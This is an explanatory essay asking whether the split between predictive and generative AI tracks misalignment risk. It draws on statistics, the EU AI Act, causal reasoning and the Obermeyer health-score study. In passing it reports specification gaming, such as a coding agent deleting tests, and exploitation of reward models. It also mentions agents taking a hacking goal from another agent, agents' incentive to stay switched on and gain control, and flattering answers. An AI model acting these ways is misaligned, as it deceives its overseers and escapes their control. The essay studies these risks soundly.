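# Whether the distinction between predictive and generative AI tracks misalignment risk

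## What the words predictive, generative and misaligned mean

People commonly sort AI products into two kinds. Predictive AI takes in a case, such as an email or a loan application, and returns a label, a score or a ranking. Generative AI takes in a request and returns open-ended content, such as text, images, audio or computer code. Spam filters and credit scores are predictive, while ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, made generative AI familiar. Misalignment is a separate concept from AI safety research. A system is misaligned when it competently pursues, or acts as if it pursued, something other than what its designers or users intended. Whether a product's kind helps predict its risk of misalignment depends partly on the facts and partly on definitions, because people use "predictive" and "generative" to make at least four different distinctions, which don't always group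 systems the same way.

The distinction between predictive and generative AI is loosest when applied to products. Caballar (2024), in the IBM explainer *Generative AI vs. predictive AI*, describes predictive AI as statistics and machine learning used for forecasting, with uses including fraud detection, sales forecasts, stock control and personalised recommendations. Caballar grants that generative systems also use prediction to produce their outputs, so the difference lies in what the customer receives. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, defines the two terms similarly but ties predictive AI to future states, behaviours or outcomes. Read strictly, this definition excludes spam filters, because an email is already spam or not when it arrives.

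Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use "predictive AI" in a narrower sense. In Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'* interview, they apply it to algorithms that governments and companies use to make decisions about people by forecasting what those people will do. Such decisions include who gets a job, who gets bail and how many days a patient needs in hospital. Narayanan sees very little in common between ChatGPT and a bank's credit score, and thinks predictive AI has by far the greater effect on people's lives.

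Some classifications add a third category, prescriptive AI. *No AI Without PI!* (2025), a paper on the analysis of business processes, lists all three and describes the boundaries between them as not crisp. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) applies "prescriptive" to methods that learn policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. A chess program that learns by playing is clearly prescriptive in this sense, but it does not fit the two-way division into predictive and generative AI.

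### How the systems learn

Most of these systems get their behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) to improve the outputs on some measure. In supervised learning, the measure is agreement with known answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a term in the European Union's AI Act, use a spam filter as their example. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the system learns how the emails' features relate to those labels, then uses what it learned to label new emails.

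In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data, so people don't have to label it. For example, a model guesses the next word of a sentence, and the correct answer is the word that actually comes next. Language models get most of their training this way, in a phase called pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future, without being shown the correct answers. The Commission's examples include a robot arm that learns to grasp objects, self-driving vehicles, and personalised recommendations in search engines. Chatbot developers also use the method after pretraining, so it is found in both predictive and generative products. Usually, people compare pairs of chatbot answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and the chatbot is then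 trained to produce answers that score well. Sometimes those answers score well only because of the reward model's errors.

Every training method fits a system to particular data or surroundings. Distribution shift is a difference between those and what the system encounters in use. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) study two forms of it in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. In a domain shift, the data come from a new source. For example, one medical benchmark has training images of tissue from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. In a subpopulation shift, the mix of cases changes. A well-known collection of celebrity photographs contains very few blond men, so a classifier of hair colour can do well in training by treating "man" as a sign of "not blond", but it then does badly on blond men.

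### The statistical distinction

Statisticians oppose "generative" to "discriminative", and both words describe ways of building something that predicts. Write x for an input, such as the words of an email, and y for a label, such as "spam". A discriminative model gives p(y|x), the probability of the label for that input. A generative model describes the data: it gives p(x|y), the probability of such an input under each label, or the joint probability p(x,y), or simply p(x). Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, use the words this way, and Bayes' rule takes a generative model the rest of the way to a classification:

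p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

If 40 per cent of a person's mail is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of ordinary mail, then the probability that an email containing "prize" is spam is (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60), or about 93 per cent. The naive Bayes classifier does this for every word at once, multiplying the probabilities as if words occurred independently within each class, which is why it is called "naive". The same model can also generate a new email by drawing a label and then drawing words according to their frequencies under that label, though the result is unlikely to be readable because each word is drawn independently.

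Logistic regression is the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes. It adds up weighted evidence from the words and converts the sum directly into p(y|x), without modelling how emails are produced. Ng and Jordan point out that the two methods choose from the same family of classifiers but fit the weights differently. Given enough data, the error of logistic regression is lower than that of naive Bayes, or at worst equal to it. But naive Bayes can get close to its own best error with far fewer examples. The number it needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to the number of features. The two methods therefore differ in accuracy and in how much data they need, but both can be used to filter spam.

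Modern definitions of a generative model mostly leave out the label. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, quotes a textbook that defines a generative model as a distribution p(x) over objects such as images, or p(x|c) when the output depends on a condition c, such as a prompt. Tewari also separates two tasks that this definition combines: producing samples and calculating how probable a given sample is. A generative adversarial network, a design once popular for images, can only produce samples. One network makes pictures, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first is trained to make pictures that the second classifies as real. The second network is an ordinary discriminative classifier, and the system has no explicit probability for a given picture.

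Language models make the overlap plainer still. They handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they rest on an identity that holds for any sequence:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

*Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model takes the tokens so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each factor on the right therefore has the form p(y|x), with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. This means the language model is exactly a classifier with a great many classes when we consider a single factor, and also exactly a generative model of text when we multiply the factors together.

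### Type of output

One can classify a model by its outputs alone, regardless of how it works. The AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that the list is partly a matter of convenience. They state that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, but is listed separately because generative systems produce so much of it.

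The type of output also depends partly on how people use the model. According to the guidelines, a system that suggests which candidate to hire makes a recommendation if a person then evaluates the suggestion, and a decision if the suggestion takes effect automatically. The model could compute the same number in both cases.

### Predictors and agents

Agency is the degree to which a system chooses outputs for their effects on the world. A pure predictor's output is judged only by its accuracy, while an agent's output is judged by its effects. A weather forecast of rain, for example, is a good prediction if it rains, whether or not people carry umbrellas. Most discussion of misalignment depends on this distinction, and "predictive" has a different meaning there than it does at a bank.

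A language model that has only been pretrained counts as a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes such models as predictors that use some model of the world to work out what text would come next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. But much human text comes from people who want something, so a good predictor of a swindler's next email will write a persuasive swindle. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a text predictor can, in some contexts, simulate goal-directed behaviour, and that in those contexts it has beliefs and goals in the same sense that a robot's motion planner does.

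Further training can move a language model away from prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base language models with versions that developers had adapted to act as assistants, and found that the adapted versions were consistently worse at assigning probabilities to text across several domains. Retraining them on language modelling did not close the gap. A chatbot can therefore be a worse generative model, in the statistical sense, than the base model it came from, while being a more typical example of generative AI in the marketing sense.

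Definitions of an agent vary. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties (persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in an open environment) and argues that current systems are new in combining them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and rejects the old objection that any goal must belong to the human operator. Its example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took their goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. The paper also gives two mathematical descriptions of an agent. In the first, an agent has a model of the world and picks actions to maximise a utility, a number that ranks outcomes. In the second, from theoretical neuroscience, an agent is an "active predictor" whose beliefs and actions both minimise a single quantity called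 free energy, so prediction and agency are hardly opposites. One product can also contain both. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping the predictor free of goals and leaving the acting to separate code that people can audit.

### Hard cases

For some purposes, combining these senses does no harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) puts "task-specific, predictive, or discriminative" models in one group and "general-purpose or generative" models in another, because lawmakers need to know whether a model has one job or many. The paper also notes cases that don't fit this grouping. BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words, was trained like models in the second group but does not produce fluent new text. Companies also use general-purpose models to screen job applicants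 and borrowers, a task that belongs to the first group.

For a question about misalignment the misfits matter more, as the following cases suggest.

| System | Statistical sense | Product category | Output | Predictor or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter using logistic regression | Discriminative | Predictive | Label | Predictor |
| Spam filter using naive Bayes | Generative | Predictive | Label | Predictor |
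| Feed ranker | Usually discriminative | Predictive | Ranking | Predictor; more of an agent if it learns from long-run reward |
| Recommender that writes item identifiers | Either, depending on the description | Predictive in use, generative in construction | Items from a catalogue | Predictor, with the same proviso |
| Language model used as a classifier | Generative | Generative model in a predictive job | Label | Predictor |
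| Pretrained language model | Generative | Generative | Open-ended text | Predictor |
| Chatbot after reinforcement learning, with tools | Generative in form | Generative | Text and actions | Agent to some degree |
| Reward model | Discriminative | Closest to predictive | Score | Predictor |
| Game player that learns from reward | Neither | Neither | Move | Agent, within the game |
| Driving system | Mixed | Neither | Steering and braking | Agent, on the road |

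A feed ranker, the program that orders posts on a social network, typically estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or answer each candidate post, combines the estimates into a score and sorts the posts by it. Some newer recommenders instead give every item a short code made of tokens and use a sequence model trained on the codes of what people watched or bought. The model generates the code of the next item one token at a time, as a language model generates text, but the customer still gets a few items from the same catalogue.

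A language model can be used as a classifier in two ways. One is to put the question in a prompt and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The other uses Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues trained a model on texts that each began with a token for their class, then measured how probable a new text was after each class token and picked the class that made it most probable. In their tests, classifiers of this sort relied less on misleading cues than discriminative ones did. By contrast, developers commonly make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

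A game-playing system assigns a probability to each move in each position, which looks like p(y|x), but it learns from winning and losing, without being told which move is correct. A driving system contains ordinary predictive components that recognise and forecast, but it also steers the car.

These definitions often classify the same system differently. Statisticians call naive Bayes generative, although a customer would call it predictive. A pretrained language model can write at any length but does not choose its words for their effects, while a game-playing system may have only thirty moves to pick from but chooses each one for its effect. The claim that generative AI is more prone to misalignment could therefore be about how engineers fitted a model, what a company sells, how open-ended the output is, or whether anything in the system aims at results. The statistical version is weak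 as a general rule, since it would make one spam filter more worrying than a nearly identical one because of how someone fitted the weights. The other versions are harder to dismiss, but evidence for one does not automatically support the rest.

### Misalignment, error, bias and misuse

Misalignment also needs a careful definition, because a system can do harm in many ways that don't involve pursuing the wrong thing. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately has the system do, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that the system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system does not know what its output will lead to. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't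 know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. They acknowledge that these areas overlap.

"Knowingly" is an awkward word for a feed ranker, even though Shah and colleagues read it very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias that training has left in a model. If misalignment requires knowledge in anything like the usual sense, most predictive systems are by definition not misaligned, and comparing them with generative ones becomes pointless. The wording "acts as if it pursued" leaves open whether the system knows anything. The test is whether the system's behaviour reliably and competently leads to a result that nobody intended.

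Suppose the owners of a feed ranker want it to show people posts they will be glad to have seen. If it shows a cooking video to someone who hates cooking, it has made a simple error. If it shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, it is biased in the social sense, meaning that it affects groups unequally. This bias can come from skewed data, a badly chosen target or accurate copying of existing practice. A propagandist who floods it with fake accounts to push a story is misusing it. The ranker is misaligned if it has learned to keep people scrolling by consistently showing each user something that makes them angry.

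"Bias" has a statistical sense as well, and Hägele and colleagues use that one to measure how much of a model's failure looks like misalignment. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance if its wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for variance's share of the total error. They sampled at least 30 responses per question from several 2025 language models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence increased the longer the models reasoned or acted. Bigger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, a trend the researchers call noisy. They expect that the failures of very capable systems will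 often look like industrial accidents.

The measure captures only one part of misalignment, consistency. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has bias but no variance, and it doesn't pursue a goal. To call a system misaligned, we would also want to see it adapt, reaching the same unintended result another way when circumstances change and the old way no longer works.

### Names for the failures and the explanations

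Researchers have names for the main ways a system comes to pursue the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* is satisfying the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a coding agent told to make the tests pass deletes them. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks for interest, and *proxy pursuit* is continuing to increase the proxy when doing so no longer serves what people want. *Shortcut learning* is relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere, as when a model trained on celebrity photographs uses "man" as a stand-in for "not blond". *Goal misgeneralization* is keeping one's capabilities in a new setting but using them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a delivery robot trained where the parcel desk was always beside a red door might navigate skillfully to the nearest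 red door in another building. *Performative prediction* is a setting in which publishing a prediction changes the outcome, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money.

Several properties, including agency, might explain why some systems fail in these ways more often, or more harmfully, than others. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly, and over what span of consequences, training or search selects for a high score. A ranker trained on the next click is optimized over a shorter span than one trained on a year of visits. *Output size* is how many different outputs a system can choose among at each step, measured in bits. A yes-or-no filter has one bit, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 16.6 bits per token. *Deployment autonomy* is how far outputs take effect without a person deciding. Some definitions of an agent include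 this in agency, but the two can occur separately. For example, a credit-scoring system with no aims can refuse loans without anyone reviewing the decisions.

Any of these factors might explain the risk that people attribute to a system being generative. In statistics, a factor *screens off* a label when the label gives no further information about the risk to anyone who already knows the factor. For example, schoolchildren with bigger shoes tend to read better, but a teacher who knows a child's age learns nothing more about the child's reading from their shoe size.

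## What it would mean for the distinction to track risk

The claim that generative AI is riskier than predictive AI, or the reverse, could mean any of three things. It could mean that category and risk are correlated, so that systems in one category fail more often or do more damage when they fail. It could mean that knowing a system's category helps predict its risk even when its agency, its deployment autonomy and the optimization pressure behind it are already known. Or it could mean that the category causes differences in risk, so that changing only what a system outputs would change its risk.

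These claims suit different decisions. An insurer who knows only a product's category can set a premium from the correlation. An inspector who has already checked how much a system does unsupervised needs to know whether the category adds any information about risk. A bank choosing between a model that writes an assessment of each loan applicant and one that returns a score needs the causal claim, because it wants to know whether changing the output will change the risk.

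Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide risk into the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity. They warn that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. The distinction between predictive and generative AI might track likelihood but not severity, for instance if predictive systems failed more often but generative failures were worse.

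### Screening off

In terms of probability, autonomy screens off output type if

P(failure | output type, autonomy) = P(failure | autonomy)

Suppose, for example, that 5 per cent of non-autonomous systems fail and 30 per cent of autonomous ones do, whatever they output. Suppose also that 10 per cent of predictive systems and 60 per cent of generative systems are autonomous. Among 1,000 predictive and 1,000 generative systems, the failures would be as follows.

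| Invented figures | Non-autonomous | Autonomous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 45 of 900 fail (5%) | 30 of 100 fail (30%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |
| Generative | 20 of 400 fail (5%) | 180 of 600 fail (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

Output type has no effect on failure in this example. Generative systems fail more than two and a half times as often as predictive systems overall only because a larger share of them are autonomous. Knowing whether a system is generative still helps someone estimate its risk if they know nothing else about it, but it doesn't improve the estimate once they know whether the system is autonomous.

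Overall rates can also hide a real difference. Suppose instead that generative systems fail less often than predictive ones at each level of autonomy, at 3 per cent without it and 10.5 per cent with it. If 60 per cent of generative systems are still autonomous, their overall rate is 7.5 per cent, the same as for predictive systems. Output type is then uncorrelated with failure, even though it makes a large difference at each level of autonomy.

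Screening off also doesn't settle what causes what. The philosopher David Papineau counts two quantities as causally linked if one causes the other, directly or through intermediaries, or if they have a common cause. Age is a common cause of shoe size and reading skill, so buying a child bigger shoes won't improve their reading. Rain can flood a cellar through an intermediary, by raising the river. The rain still causes the flood, even though someone who knows the river's height may learn nothing more about the flood from the rainfall.

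Autonomy could be either a reason for choosing a generative model or a result of choosing one. Some companies may decide they want an unsupervised assistant and then pick a generative model for the job. If they switched to a predictive model and left it equally unsupervised, the failure rate in the invented example would stay at 20 per cent. Other companies may buy a generative model, discover that it can write emails and run code, and only then stop supervising it. If they switched to a predictive model, the rate could fall to 7.5 per cent because staff would go back to checking the results.

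On a theory of causation from Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, whether a system's output type counts as a cause depends on timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, the theory holds that one event causes another if it raises the other's probability and nothing earlier or simultaneous screens it off. Output type could therefore still be a cause even if someone later decided to stop supervising the system.

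### How European law sorts the risk

The European Union's AI Act supports the view that the most serious risks come from general-purpose models, which are mostly generative. In Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators write that such models could pose "systemic risks" that grow with the models' capabilities and reach. The examples include major accidents, help with making weapons, disinformation, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last of these is misalignment, but most of the list concerns misuse, bias or accidents. The European Commission also counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks.

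The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the result as two schemes, which regulate systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

The Act classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and most of them involve scoring, ranking or classifying people. These include filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness, pricing health insurance, prioritising emergency calls and assessing whether someone will reoffend. But the list also includes programs that help judges interpret the law, and many of those would be generative.

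Article 6 exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. A system that performs a narrow procedural task may qualify, though one that profiles people never does. The European Commission gives the example of a job-matching system that cannot use the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. This test is close to deployment autonomy, since it depends on how much the output affects what happens.

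Output type has a more explicit role in the rules for models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that a model able to generate such content flexibly can do many different tasks. It allows exceptions for narrow models that meet both criteria and for versatile models that fall below the threshold. Both computation and output type are proxies here. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

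The legal test for whether these models pose systemic risk is based on capability. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for being general-purpose. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the types of input and output, the level of autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

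| Legal category | What decides membership | Role of output type |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | The practice itself | Matters for one ban, on generating sexual imagery of people without consent or of children |
| High-risk system | Area of use and influence on decisions | None |
| System with transparency duties | Mainly whether it talks to people or produces content | Often decisive |
| General-purpose model | Generality | Part of the usual test |
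| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capability or impact | One criterion among several |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and recognising emotions at work. Most involve classifying people. The transparency duties depend most directly on output, but they exist so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a fake, which is a separate concern from misalignment. The law uses output type to help identify general-purpose models, then relies mainly on other properties to decide how dangerous they are. But the legislators listed output type in Annex XIII alongside autonomy and tools, which implies that it might still be informative when those are known.

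### Harm today and loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry about the wrong category of AI. In the Princeton Engineering interview, Narayanan cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's rule of thumb that people shouldn't worry about a risk if it is in the news. News coverage favours exotic risks and is mostly about generative AI, while predictive systems make consequential decisions out of public view. For example, many employers buy screening software from the same vendor, so an applicant the software rejects once may be rejected repeatedly.

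Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) describes two cases. Some insurers in Medicare, the American health scheme for people over 65, used software to predict how long patients would need care. It estimated 17 days for one 85-year-old woman, and her insurance payments stopped after that, although she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. In 2013, the insurer Allstate wanted to use AI to set prices in Maryland. The tool would have sharply raised prices for a group in which people over 62 were heavily overrepresented, perhaps because older customers are less likely to shop around. Maryland refused, but the book reports that Allstate uses the tool in at least ten other states.

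These cases are about harm in general rather than misalignment. The 17-day estimate was wrong, and the insurer made the error worse by treating the estimate as a cut-off. Allstate wanted to make more money without losing too many customers, and its tool seems to have served that aim well. A tool that works as intended is not misaligned, even if the plan it serves is objectionable. The book's broader criticism, that many predictions about individuals are barely better than guesses, is also about error.

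Narayanan and Kapoor also compare total effects, which depend on how many systems are in use and how often each one fails. If the invented example had 10,000 predictive systems and still 1,000 generative ones, the predictive systems would produce 750 failures and the generative ones 200. Predictive AI could therefore do more harm today even if a typical generative system were riskier.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to agency instead. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is and what actions are open to it, which they call its affordances. A fully paralysed person may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They worry that an agent has reason to stay switched on and gain control of its surroundings, because both help with almost any goal. If developers specify the goal badly, or training instils a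 different one, people could permanently lose control of a capable agent.

This position directly concerns misalignment, though the paper also discusses people who might release dangerous agents on purpose. Bengio and colleagues think the harm could extend to human extinction but say its likelihood is very hard to establish, and they appeal to the precautionary principle. In the earlier *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. At the time, there were no public examples of an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes. Hadshar also suggested that such behaviour might require systems to pursue goals more consistently than those of 2023 did.

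Agency does not correspond neatly to either product category. The non-agentic "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose would produce theories and answer questions, so a customer might well call it generative. They also think training on human text can be dangerous, because a model that imitates people might acquire human goals such as self-preservation. If so, being generative could raise the risk by making a system more agentic. Agency would then be an intermediate cause, like the river in the flood example.

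### The case against the distinction

The argument that the distinction says little about misalignment has three premises:

1. Predictive and generative systems show the same kinds of failure.
2. How often and how badly a system fails depends on other variables, chiefly optimization pressure, agency and deployment autonomy.
3. When those variables are held fixed, output type adds little.

If all three are true, the categories are at best a rough guide for people who can't measure the variables that matter. Output type could still affect risk indirectly, by leading companies to give a system more autonomy, even if it doesn't help predict risk once autonomy is known.

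Some evidence supports the claim that the failures are shared. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, including a database of more than 70 examples. The cases in the review range from a health-care score that predicted costs instead of illness to a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect points. Hadshar also considered false statements by language models, but noted that these may only show a lack of ability. Most of the clear examples came from toy environments, and a list of examples shows that a failure can happen without showing how common it is.

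A critic could also say that "specification gaming" covers two different problems. People chose the wrong target for the health-care score, and the model predicted that target. The boat-racing program found, by trial and error, a loophole its designers had not noticed. If finding loopholes is what makes specification gaming dangerous, then cases in which people merely picked a bad label are weak evidence of that danger. The premise would be false if some serious failure appeared only in generative systems, even after researchers had trained predictive systems just as hard and given them as much freedom. Strategic deception is a plausible candidate, because a system that can write has many more ways to mislead people than one that returns a score. But a score can be deliberately false too, so this needs testing.

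Researchers can test whether the other variables drive failure by changing them within a single category. For example, they could give one language model different amounts of reinforcement learning, or different permissions, and see whether its failures become more frequent or more severe. If large changes made no difference, the second premise would be false. Hadshar describes two early results that fit the premise. In one, larger language models and those with more training on human feedback gave more flattering answers. In the other, more capable reinforcement-learning agents strayed further from the intended goal when their reward was badly specified, sometimes quite suddenly. These results also suggest that researchers should include capability among the variables, because a comparison that left it out might attribute its effect to agency or output type.

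The claim that output type adds little is the hardest to test, because testing it requires matched systems. Suppose two models screen loan applications, one by returning a score and the other by writing an assessment. Researchers would have to give them the same data, the same training signal and the same power to approve loans, then check how often each pursued something nobody intended. A consistent gap that also appeared on other tasks would refute the claim.

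Some of the combinations needed for such a comparison may hardly exist. The invented example includes 100 autonomous predictive systems, but if almost every highly agentic system in the real world is generative, there will be few agentic predictive systems to compare with the generative ones. Crude measurements can also create a false gap. If inspectors record a system as supervised whenever a person is nominally in charge, they will group a chatbot that works for hours between checks with a scoring system whose output a clerk reads every time. A difference in failures caused by supervision might then look like an effect of output type.

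The remaining problem is that Bengio and colleagues define agency to include affordances. A system that can write anything usually has more affordances than one that can only answer yes or no, so researchers who hold agency fixed in this broad sense also hold much of the output fixed. The premise then becomes true almost by definition. A fair test needs to measure output size separately from how far a system chooses outputs for their effects.

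### Why incident counts cannot settle it alone

Counting reported failures is a poor way to compare the two categories, because the count also depends on how many systems are in use and how likely anyone is to notice a failure. Suppose, in the invented example with 1,000 systems of each kind, that the public hears about half of the generative failures but only one in twenty of the predictive ones. There would then be 100 reported generative failures and about four predictive ones, a ratio of more than twenty-five to one, when the true ratio is less than three to one.

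The direction of this bias in real records is uncertain, but there are reasons to think predictive failures are underreported. A strange answer from a chatbot is easy to photograph and share, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Narayanan contrasts newsworthy and invisible harms in the Princeton Engineering interview, which also suggests underreporting, but he argues from experience and does not measure how many failures go unreported.

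The timing of EU rules could add to the imbalance. According to the European Commission, makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents, among other duties, since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses apply later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force from 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended their deadlines. The European Parliament now gives these as December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Official records may therefore cover large generative models more fully for some time.

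Someone making a complete count would still have to decide what counts as one incident and which incidents involve misalignment. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or as hundreds, one for each agent. A wrongly refused loan might come from an error, a biased dataset, a bad proxy or a deliberate bank policy, and it's often impossible to tell which from a short news report.

Counts are also least informative about the severe outcomes that worry Bengio and colleagues, because a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. For ordinary failures, a more useful record would list the systems in use as well as those that failed, with each one's training, permissions and level of supervision. Researchers would also need to test a random sample of systems for unreported failures.

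## Specification gaming in classifiers and scoring systems

The health-care score and the boat-racing program in Hadshar's review are both examples of specification gaming only if the definition is read loosely. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and the health-care score fits that wording. But the article also describes the problem as an agent exploiting a loophole, and its examples are of agents that found one. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to flip the red block over instead.

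### What fixed labels rule out

In supervised learning, training adjusts a model f to lower its average loss over n labelled examples:

L(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the model's output and the label. The model's outputs don't affect which example comes next, and they normally can't alter the labels, which people fix before training starts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets and which rewards are available. The boat-racing program could raise its score by steering to a place where points were easy to collect. A spam filter can't choose its examples, so it can lower its loss only by giving outputs closer to the labels.

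Classifiers and scoring systems can still go wrong in at least three ways. The first is a bad target, where the labels stand for the wrong thing, so a system can predict them perfectly without predicting what anyone wanted to know. The second is an exploited flaw, where the examples or the scoring procedure reveal the labels through a clue unrelated to the task, and the system learns to use that clue during training. The third is gaming by people, who work out how a system in use scores them and change their behavior to get a better result.

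To tell these apart, one can repair the suspected flaw, keep the task and labels the same, and measure the model's score again. If the score collapses, the model had exploited the flaw, because its success depended on something the real task doesn't require. If the target is bad, there is no such flaw to repair, and the model keeps scoring well until someone replaces the labels. When people game the system, performance declines over time, although ordinary distribution shift can cause a similar decline. Only exploiting a flaw is specification gaming by the learner in the narrow sense of finding a loophole.

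The test doesn't settle every case. A skin-cancer classifier that treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy would also do worse without the rulers, but researchers usually call its reliance on them shortcut learning. The difference between a shortcut and an exploited flaw is partly a matter of convention.

### The health-risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had access to the product's inputs, outputs and training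 target, which is unusual for outsiders.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to the training label, the patient's total medical costs. Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons include barriers to getting care and worse relations between Black patients and the health system.

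If R is the score, C is the cost that followed and H is the number of chronic conditions, the results amount to this:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

The first line means the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The second line means it understated how ill Black patients were. To see how much this affected admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. Among the patients automatically put forward, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

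They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and tested them on patients left out of training. The table gives results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
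| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have justified using any of them. But changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group.

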